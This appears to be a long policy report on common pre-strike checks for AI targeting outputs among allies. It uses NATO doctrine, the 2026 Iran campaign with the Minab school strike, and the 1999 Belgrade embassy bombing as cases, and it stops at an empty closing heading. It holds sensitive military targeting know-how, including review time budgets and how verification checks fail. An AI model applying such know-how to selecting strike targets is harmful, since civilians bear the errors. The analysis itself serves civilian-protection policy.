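# Shared standards among allied governments, technology companies and international bodies for checking AI targeting outputs

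## What a pre-strike check is and who would have to share one

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find, rank and recommend targets. The software works through satellite images, intercepted communications and other data faster than analysts can. For example, it might flag a building as a probable ammunition store or a vehicle as probably part of an air defense battery. A pre-strike check is any test that such an output must pass before anyone uses force based on it. Most of these tests are older than the software. Allies often act on one another's data and software, so a mistake in one country's system can lead to an air strike by another. Governments, NATO, the United Nations and the companies that supply the software have produced principles, partial standards and many proposals, but they have not published an agreed joint standard for the checks themselves.

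Suppose that a coalition under NATO command is fighting near a mid-sized town. One member's AI system flags a warehouse on the outskirts as a rocket store, with a score of 0.91 out of 1. The grounds are a satellite image of military-looking trucks at the loading dock, and a phone linked to a rocket unit that connected to the nearest mast on two nights. A clinic stands 150 meters away. The aircraft that would drop the bomb belongs to a different member, whose officers have never seen how the software works. (The warehouse is invented.)

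### The warehouse in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from a commander's aim, through the choice and approval of targets, to the strike and its assessment. The 2021 edition of NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides the cycle into six phases. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) describes these phases as a series of filters that narrow a large pool of candidate targets. This helps show where an AI output enters the cycle and which filters it must still pass.

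Phase one is guidance. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad "target sets", and the commander sets objectives within them. If no approved set includes rocket storage, the warehouse cannot move to the next phase unless the Council agrees to add it.

The software's nomination arrives in phase two, target development, where most of the checking happens. Intelligence staff assess whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, which NATO calls quality control. For an AI output, this largely means checking the source and date of the data. An analyst cannot do that with only the label and the 0.91. She needs the satellite image and its date, because an eleven-day-old picture shows only what was at the loading dock eleven days ago. She also needs to know whether the trucks and the phone are independent evidence, or whether someone looked for trucks there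 because of the phone. Software can do part of this work by comparing a nomination with other data, but Sari notes that judging the credibility of intelligence is much harder to automate.

The staff also check the site against the no-strike list, a database of places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack without special authority. The clinic should be on the list, but if it opened last month it may well not have been added yet, and the check would find no match even though the clinic is there. The commander of the joint force then chairs a validation board, supported by legal and intelligence officers, that decides whether the warehouse is a valid target.

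Phase three matches a weapon to the target and produces a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one, in which certified analysts vary the weapon, the method of attack and the hour. Using a small bomb at three in the morning might reduce the expected casualties at the warehouse to almost zero. But the estimate relies on phase two's identification of the building. If the building is really a flour depot with a night shift, the estimate will be too low even if the analysts calculated it correctly.

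Approval comes in phase four. The Council authorizes a level of collateral damage for each operation, and commanders receive shares of that authority. If the expected collateral damage from striking a target exceeds a commander's share, the decision goes to someone with more authority. Even below the limit, the commander must decide whether the expected harm would be excessive. Under the doctrine, the estimate is meant to "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". The state that owns the aircraft also has a say.

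In phase five the crew needs positive identification, the required degree of certainty that the object is the intended lawful target. NATO splits this into location and function. A warehouse's location is easy to confirm because it does not move. Its function is harder to confirm because a rocket store and a flour depot can look much the same from the air, so the crew in effect relies on the work done in phase two. Phase six assesses the result.

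Legal advisers take part from the beginning, and NATO wants formal records of decisions and advice, especially in phases two and four. Those records may be the only part of a state's reasoning that its allies can inspect.

Staff follow this procedure when there is time. If trucks start loading rockets this afternoon, the staff switch to "dynamic" targeting, which usually covers the current 24 hours, and apply the same criteria in a shorter, less formal process. Armed forces adopt AI largely for speed, so a common check that works only at the slower pace would miss many of the cases they adopted AI for.

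### The legal duties behind the checks

The steps put into practice a few rules in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that the enemy emptied last week and does not plan to use again probably fails both tests, so the date of the image matters legally as well as technically.

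The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 also requires precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025) that attackers must exhaust precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, a staff that goes straight from the AI label to the casualty estimate has skipped a duty, even if the estimate is careful.

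A score of 0.91 does not settle the matter. It is only the model's own score, and it need not mean that 91 of every 100 buildings with that score hold rockets. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object such as a house or school is serving military action, attackers must presume that it is not. The treaty sets no percentage at which doubt ends, and NATO defines positive identification by "reasonable certainty", also without a number.

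Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review.

Not every ally has accepted the treaty. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States had signed without ratifying and Turkey had not signed. This matters less for target verification, which Sari treats as customary law that also binds states outside the treaty. Whether customary law also requires weapons reviews is more contestable. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* only that the duty is "arguably" customary.

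### Software that advises and weapons that act

The system that flagged the warehouse is an AI decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that autonomous weapons work only at the execution stage of the targeting cycle, while decision support can be used in nearly all of it. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a flour depot for a rocket store, it bombs the depot, but the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

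Most of the international rule-making concerns autonomous weapons. The UN has discussed them for more than ten years, and Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) argues that this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI. The working text of 5 June 2026, which Sari reproduces, covers weapons that can identify, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. It leaves out cases in which the people planning the attack determine the specific target. The warehouse strike falls outside the text for two reasons, since the software does not attack anything and a human commander picked the building. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition even of autonomous weapons.

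Many of the safeguards used for autonomous weapons would do little good in decision support. Designers limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and give operators a way to stop it. These measures don't help if a misinformed officer sends the weapon to the wrong place. SIPRI argues that what matters for decision support is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. Speed makes that harder, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny.

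American policy shows the same gap. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's summary in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), its procedures are meant to ensure that these systems work as intended, stay within a geographic area, can be stopped and resist manipulation. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

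That would close the gap, but the boundary is hard to draw. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, points out that decision-support tools can help with nearly any process that turns large amounts of varied data into decisions, so a loose definition would subject supply planning to weapons rules. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue for regulating particular kinds of system rather than "AI" as a whole. They treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets. The truck detector and the program that put the warehouse on a list might then need different tests, even if one company sells them as one product.

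A product's label also doesn't settle which rules ought to apply to it. The American Patriot air defense system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. SIPRI warns that decision-support software effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. A shared check would probably work better if it specified what a person must do with an output at each step, rather than starting from the type of machine. The duties in Additional Protocol I cover the warehouse strike in any case, because they apply to attacks, so the gap is in the more detailed rules on testing, review and human control.

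### Before fielding, before the strike and after it

Some checks take place before a system enters service. Engineers test whether the system does what it should in its conditions of use, work they call TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The weapons review is also one of these checks, if the state accepts that targeting software needs one. These checks concern the system in general. Suppose tests show that 95 of every 100 buildings the model labels as rocket stores are rocket stores. In a campaign with 1,000 such labels, about 50 buildings will be something else, and the test results can't be used to identify them. Good test results therefore cannot replace a check on the particular building on the day of the strike.

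Approval before fielding also becomes outdated. Assaad and Dorsey point out that a single review may not be enough because models can change after deployment, and that users find new purposes for a tool. Their example is Project Maven, an American program that began as video analysis and that operators later used for targeting. If the warehouse software was reviewed only for counting trucks, its use in choosing what to bomb has not been reviewed.

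If one ally rushes this stage, every ally is exposed to the risk. The officers whose aircraft would bomb the warehouse have no test results of their own to rely on. In a letter to the US defense secretary about the order to revise Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026) raised the risk to American troops, allies and partners, and asked how the department would mitigate it if a revision compressed testing.

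NATO doctrine calls for an assessment of physical and functional damage after a strike, an account of the actual collateral damage and a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Staff can easily misread the results in a way that makes the software look more accurate than it is. An image of a collapsed roof confirms that the bomb hit the warehouse, but not that there were rockets inside. If the warehouse held flour and staff log the hit as a success, the error enters the statistics as a correct identification. Unless somebody reports the error to whoever maintains the model, the model may well flag other flour depots too.

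### Four meanings of "standard"

Officials and companies that call for a common standard may mean quite different things by "standard". Even official usage is loose. AJP-3.9, for example, is formally a NATO standard, but NATO intends it as guidance for commanders.

A principle states an aim, for instance that people must exercise appropriate judgement over strikes that AI supports. Every ally could sign it, and each could still either bomb or spare the same warehouse without obviously violating the principle.

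Process requirements are more demanding because they specify what someone must do. For example, an analyst who has not seen the 0.91 score must examine the raw image, and the legal adviser's opinion must go on file. Intelligence staff must coordinate quality control at least one command level above the joint force, as NATO doctrine already provides. An ally can find out afterwards whether these things happened, but it is much harder to find out how long the analyst looked at the image.

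A data format specifies what information accompanies a nomination and how it is recorded, including the coordinates, the date and sensor of each image, and the version of the model. This supports interoperability, the ability of allied forces and systems to exchange data and act together. NATO has made a start with its electronic target folders and a shared database that draws mainly on an American one. If the format has no field for the date of the image, the ally providing the aircraft may never learn that the image is eleven days old. But a correctly formatted record can still contain a wrong identification, such as a flour depot labelled as a rocket store.

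A numerical threshold might rule out any image more than 48 hours old. An authority threshold sets the conditions under which a state permits a given use of force, including who must approve it. For example, a strike estimated to kill more than a certain number of civilians would go to a higher commander. Of the four, only a threshold would by itself have stopped a strike based on that old image. The alliance has also fixed less about thresholds in advance than about the other three. The North Atlantic Council sets the permitted level of collateral damage for each operation, and members often set their own levels under national law and policy.

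NATO usually binds members to common practice through a STANAG, a standardization agreement that they ratify and then implement nationally. This suits procedures and data formats fairly well, but a ceiling on expected civilian deaths would be a much bigger commitment for a parliament or defense ministry to accept.

### Who holds what

The officer whose aircraft would carry the bomb needs answers from people who do not work for her. Governments hold the authority to strike and most of the intelligence. NATO relies on its members for target material, and the states that use a weapon typically keep the technical data behind its casualty estimates. Some allies may therefore be unable to rerun the estimate for the warehouse.

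The provider, meaning the company that supplies the AI model or the targeting software built around it, is best placed to know what data the model was trained on, where it tends to fail and what the last update changed. It may know that the model confuses food depots with arms stores but never see the image of the depot being checked. Assaad and Dorsey want states to make demonstrated compliance a condition of purchase. A government probably has the most leverage to get this knowledge from a provider before it buys the system, and allies that borrow the system later will have less.

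An alliance contributes common procedures, including shared phases, lists and boards, and software in which members can open the same target folder. NATO depends on national capabilities for collateral damage estimates, precise target coordinates and matching weapons to targets. When fighting takes place on a partner's territory, NATO may also need that country to supply a list of places not to strike, because the partner is most likely to know about recent changes such as a newly opened clinic.

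Nearly every state has a seat in UN bodies, including states outside any alliance and states where the bombs would fall, so a rule agreed there could apply to armies that will never see a NATO procedure. But the UN has neither the satellite image nor the model, and its members could not check anything about the warehouse without the agreement of the states that do.

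## The 2026 Iran campaign and the limits of checking at high volume

Reviewers in the warehouse example have a single building to consider and may have days to do it. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and used AI software to help find and rank them. The campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February alongside Israeli strikes. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Much of the record is still secret, but enough is public to give some idea of how much checking is possible at this pace and how the school was hit despite the existing checks.

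### What Maven and Claude did

American planners relied mainly on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is made by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also identify the unit best placed to hit a target and suggest munitions. Maven suggested targets while planners prepared for the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). It supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

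Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did differ. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the military used language models to identify and prioritize targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on that provides a sophisticated interface to older parts of Maven, which work without it. A tester would need to know which account is right, because a bad summary of an intelligence report is a different failure from a bad detection in a satellite image. The Pentagon is also replacing Claude with rival models after a contract dispute with Anthropic, so tests of Maven with Claude may be of little use in judging Maven with its replacements.

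Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the campaign. He said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

### How many targets

Shoker and Dorsey give a figure of roughly 1,000 targets a day. The official total of 13,000 targets over 38 days works out to about 342 a day, so the two figures cannot both be the average number of targets struck per day.

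The higher figure fits the opening day. Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury* reports that American aircraft struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After that the pace fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000. The total passed 11,000 in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and 13,000 in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April. Dividing these rounded totals by the number of days gives approximate rates:

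| Period | Targets struck by the end | Daily average since the start | Daily average within the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | over 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | about 6,000 | 460 | 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | over 11,000 | 380 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | over 13,000 | 342 | 220 |

It is also possible that "1,000 a day" refers to targets the software generated, many of which were never struck. A count of the nominations that reviewers rejected would help settle this and show whether the review changed anything. The fact sheets count only targets struck. They also leave out Israel, which says it had hit 3,400 targets by 11 March.

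General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the targets were dynamic, meaning they emerged in real time, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. That leaves roughly 9,000 that staff could, in principle, have examined before the day of the strike.

### The time budget

If two people each spent 30 minutes on every target (an assumption, not a figure from the campaign), each target would take one person-hour. In that time they would compare a recent image with an older one, search the no-strike list and a public map, and write down what they found. Checking 342 targets a day would take 342 person-hours, or about 43 eight-hour shifts, and checking 1,000 would take 125 shifts.

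These numbers are large but not impossible. The New York Times reported that the two main American intelligence agencies for this work have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional commands. These analysts have other duties, but they could probably have done a half-hour check of each target on most days of the war. The 9,000 or so targets that were not dynamic would need about 9,000 person-hours, which fifty analysts could work through in 23 shifts each. American planners had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, but they would still have to check each one again shortly before the strike, because a check made a year earlier would miss a school that had opened since.

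A deeper check would take much more staff time. If each person checking a target needs four hours, perhaps because they must request a new satellite image or find someone who reads Persian, every target takes a full shift. Checking would then take 342 shifts a day at the average pace and 1,000 on the opening day. An ally that repeated the checks itself would need the same number again.

It is also harder to add senior officers than analysts. The Washington Post reported that a three-star commander usually gives approval. An officer who approved 342 targets alone in a twelve-hour day would have about two minutes for each, or about 43 seconds if there were 1,000. Dynamic targets averaged about 105 a day, but they arrive unevenly, and twenty might come in during the same hour.

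A standard that requires only "human review" would not prevent any of this. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target. At that speed, one person could validate 342 targets in under two hours, and all of them would count as reviewed. A joint standard would have to specify what the reviewer looks at, and probably cap how many targets one person may clear in a shift.

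### Palantir's search around the target

Software can do part of this work. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool called the Collateral Concern Check Framework, which Palantir engineers demonstrated in June 2025. The tool searches within a set radius of the proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may gather. It always searches the global no-strike list. The customer chooses the radius, any other lists to search, and how many times the check must run during targeting.

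Those three settings largely determine how well the check works. A search within 100 meters of the warehouse would miss the clinic, which is 150 meters away. A search within 200 meters would find it, but only if the clinic is on one of the lists. A check run only at nomination would also miss anything added to the lists between then and the strike.

Two allies could therefore both report that a target had passed its collateral check and mean different things. A joint standard would have to set a minimum radius (presumably larger for larger bombs), a minimum set of lists with a maximum age for each, and the points in the targeting cycle at which the search must run. A very large radius would be a poor choice because it would produce too many warnings. A 500-meter circle covers 25 times the area of a 100-meter one, and in a city the search would find a listed site for nearly every target, so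 analysts would probably start to click past the warnings.

Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs from social media and reports from aid organizations. Optional AI tools scan this material for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects each finding. This would help account for people who move around, but it would also add work for analysts, who would have to judge things like whether a three-day-old post shows families sheltering in a particular building.

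### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances and a sports field, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post found that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

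Iranian officials first reported at least 175 dead, and state media later said 168 children and 14 adults had been killed. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the conflict research group Airwars, which records victims' names and ages, puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. American responsibility is not seriously in doubt. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the adjacent base, no other country in the war uses Tomahawks, and a preliminary American investigation reached the same conclusion in March.

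The Pentagon has been slow to say more. Lawmakers cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* said that a general from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper called the inquiry "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest. The account below therefore relies mostly on unnamed officials, and some of it may be wrong.

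The data failure is the best supported part. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had labelled the building as military, and CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from that outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

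The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the play area had already been visible for two years. A rule against old images might then have helped only if it had also made somebody question the label, because an analyst who opens a new image to confirm that a building is naval may well overlook signs that it isn't.

Less is certain about the human review. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this is right, a check on the age of the data worked, but senior commanders overrode it. A joint standard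 would then need a rule on overrides as well, such as requiring a second officer to agree and both officers to record their reasons.

It is still unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that tests the accuracy of the intelligence. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but nobody has established that they did. One person told The Washington Post that the military had approved the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon has confirmed neither.

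The role of AI is the most disputed part. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely. A former official told The Washington Post that the site was probably on a target list long before the war. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an allegation that Maven took the wrong classification from the database. Klare writes both that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list and that it is unclear whether AI played a role.

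These accounts can be reconciled if Maven passed on the DIA's mistake without having made it. In that case, a test of the software would have found nothing wrong, and a reviewer who compared Maven's output with the DIA database would have found that they matched. Comparing the output with a source that did not depend on the database might have saved the school. Several such sources were available. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and Hudson notes that it had a public website.

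Human analysts have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA relied on outdated maps and gave the military wrong targeting data. The resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Allies did not catch the mistake at Minab either. Much of the target list came from Israeli intelligence, but two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that the Americans had not cross-checked this target with them. It is not known whether Israel supplied any of the information about the school. Allies also had little chance to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources say that CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned in interviews, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. An American official replied that the independent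 investigation was meant to replace that review.

### Fewer people to look for civilians

Some of this work belonged to the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian harm and grew out of a 2018 requirement from Congress. Shoker and Dorsey, citing the Pentagon's annual report, write that the Center's staff fell from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. They call this a cut of about two-thirds, but on those figures it is closer to 78 percent. The cuts came before the war, so the Center had about nine people when planners compiled the largest target list in years. ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to carry out its civilian-harm program.

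According to the same annual report, the Center developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which might partly make up for the missing staff. Together, they reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. If the half-hour check above were shortened by the same proportion, each reviewer would need 54 seconds per target, and the day's work on 342 targets would fall from 43 shifts to a little more than one.

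That would be a remarkable gain in speed, but it doesn't show whether the faster check is accurate. To test that, the Army would have to plant some schools and clinics in the exercise data and count how many each method missed. Shoker and Dorsey similarly object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. They also ask why the military was not already using the tools if they really protect civilians.

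### Does AI make strikes more precise?

On 2 March, two days after the school strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the campaign the "most-precise aerial operation in history", according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. A better argument for AI comes from Albergotti, who points out that the analysts at Minab missed small changes in satellite images and information anyone could have found online, both of which software is good at noticing. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing every target with services such as Google Maps and flagging oddities for a person to check. This would cost little, and it would quite possibly have worked at Minab.

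Faster checking could also allow more careful rules. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations over Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. Commanders facing delays like that will want to drop the checks altogether, but may be more willing to keep one that takes minutes.

The difficulty is that the military can use the time AI saves to pursue more targets. Most reported uses of AI in Iran were for finding, ranking and striking targets, and far fewer were for finding reasons not to strike. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could improve militaries' record but sees a tension between its speed and checking thoroughly who is in the area.

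Direct evidence on accuracy is thin. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are not a reliable guide to the 2026 system. They also measure how well objects such as trucks are recognized, while the error at Minab was about what a building was used for.

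Airwars has documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, about 43 a day. Shoker and Dorsey contrast this with the claims of precision. But they also mention a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day in the opening campaign in Iraq in 2003, which on its face was deadlier for civilians. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of AI. The Iraq campaign included a ground invasion, the deaths in Iran come from Israeli as well as American strikes, and nobody has published how many of the deaths came from strikes on targets nominated by software. A fair test would require the military to record, for each strike, what the software recommended, what the reviewers changed and what was in the building.

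A war with a major power would leave even less time for checking. Deptula expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. Ten thousand targets would need 1,250 shifts a day under the half-hour rule. Deptula says he would not apply these collateral checks when trying to stop an invasion of Taiwan, and argues that the important targets would be far from civilians. A Pentagon official who spoke to the same magazine was more worried, because Chinese jamming could send weapons off course and relying on speed raises the risk to civilians. Allies who agree on a standard in peacetime would have to decide whether it still applies in such a war or lapses above a certain number of targets.

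### Proposals in Congress

Hudson reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps plan operations, develop targets or choose weapons, or that has a real influence on recommendations to strike. That would cover Maven and narrow the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves around software that only advises. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, report that senators are also taking steps to restrict the military's use of AI, though these steps leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

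Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That is hard to dispute if the approval takes 43 seconds. Congress would need to know how long approvals took in Iran before it could set a sensible minimum time in law, but in July some two dozen Democratic senators were still asking the Pentagon for its findings on Minab alone.

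Hudson goes further and proposes a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the system involved would be suspended from comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals, and the Pentagon would have to explain publicly what part the system played. The rule would create a strong incentive to get the checks right beforehand. It would also be very disruptive. Maven supported nearly every strike, so a broad reading of "comparable missions" could have halted most of the campaign in its first week. A narrower version might suspend only strikes on fixed targets whose database entries nobody had re-verified. That would have addressed the fault at Minab more directly and left commanders free to use Maven for everything else.

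## Coalition air campaigns in which each ally could refuse a target

Israeli officials say the United States did not cross-check the school at Minab with Israel before striking it. Earlier coalitions had procedures for involving allies. Each ally could keep its own aircraft out of a strike it thought unlawful or unwise in the campaigns over Kosovo in 1999, Libya in 2011 and Islamic State territory from 2014. People rather than AI models recommended the targets, but these campaigns are the closest precedent for a shared pre-strike check among allies. The checks failed badly in Belgrade in 1999 and at Hawija in Iraq in 2015. In both cases, the later reviewers relied on much the same information as the people whose work they were checking.

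### Kosovo and the two-week review

Starting on 24 March 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Yugoslav violence against Kosovo's Albanians. Headquarters in the field and agencies in Washington nominated targets, and an American task force called Noble Anvil was responsible for all NATO targeting. The alliance approved only about 50 targets in advance, mostly air defenses, because it expected to need two days of strikes.

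When Yugoslavia did not give in, governments asked to see individual fixed targets. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes reviews at several levels above the commanding general. Reviewers often included the American president and defense secretary, the North Atlantic Council and some individual allies. They considered the likely civilian harm and the target's political sensitivity, and the process often added two weeks. Of 778 fixed targets that the general had approved, 495 (64 percent) needed higher approval, and more than 150 were still waiting when the war ended. Later in the campaign, the general could approve mobile targets on his own, as well as fixed targets where he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

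Planners received target approvals piecemeal. To stop production at an oil refinery, they submitted several targets there but received permission for only some, so the refinery was never completely disabled. Other targets lost their approval so late that aircraft already on the way turned back. GAO does not name any ally that refused a target, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from allies and how much from Washington, which was reviewing many of the same targets.

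### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The crew believed they were bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought military equipment. The headquarters was about 300 meters from the embassy.

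The details come from American officials. China rejected their explanation, and that October the newspapers The Observer and Politiken concluded that the bombing was deliberate, according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. The officials denied this. Their account of the checks is still the most detailed, and much of it embarrasses the agencies that wrote it.

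The CIA nominated the target, a directorate at Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade. Bombs need coordinates, and none of the three maps the CIA used showed the directorate. *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the explanation Pickering gave in Beijing as the American envoy, describes how an intelligence officer estimated the location. The officer started from the known addresses of two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, about a mile to the east, then drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and carried the house numbers across. This assumed that if number 20 was halfway along one street, it would also be halfway along the next. Soldiers use this method to find the approximate location of something. The numbering in New Belgrade did not follow the pattern, and the lines led to the Chinese embassy.

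Several later checks could have caught this:

- Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the nomination. Nobody explained or questioned the method, and the target package contained no warning that the location was approximate. The mistake "took on the mantle of fact", as the agency's director put it in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).
- US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that a mapping analyst had entered in a database. They matched, but the check was circular and could not reveal that the original location was wrong.
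- Staff searched for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby. Every database still had the Chinese embassy at its old address, four miles away, which it had left in 1996. The "no-hit" list had the same error because nobody had built it independently of the target databases.
- Analysts examined satellite images and saw no flags or other markings.

Out-of-date maps were only part of the problem. The embassy's correct address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building. The people involved in the targeting were not looking for an embassy, so they did not ask those officials.

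One intelligence officer had doubts. He heard about the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away from the chosen location. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts. He had no established way to put a target on hold, and he left for a training course without passing the information on. He returned on the afternoon of 7 May to learn that the strike was that night, and by the time he reached someone in Naples the bomber was on its way. The people there understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

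In his testimony to Congress as deputy defense secretary, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) said that senior officers normally assumed a target's location was right and asked only about its military value and the civilian risk. He thought they would have objected if the target folder had described how the analyst found the building. He suggested putting that description in the folder, with stricter standards for city offices than for large, distinctive sites such as refineries. A similar rule would help reviewers who receive only a label and a score from an AI system.

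Hamre also counted 30 cases of unintended damage among more than 900 targets. To his knowledge, the embassy strike was the only case in which staff had identified the wrong building as the location of a legitimate target. He said the system for locating targets appeared to have worked for 99.9 percent of them. That figure may be too high, because investigators had not yet explained 14 of the 30 cases.

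### What a second check adds

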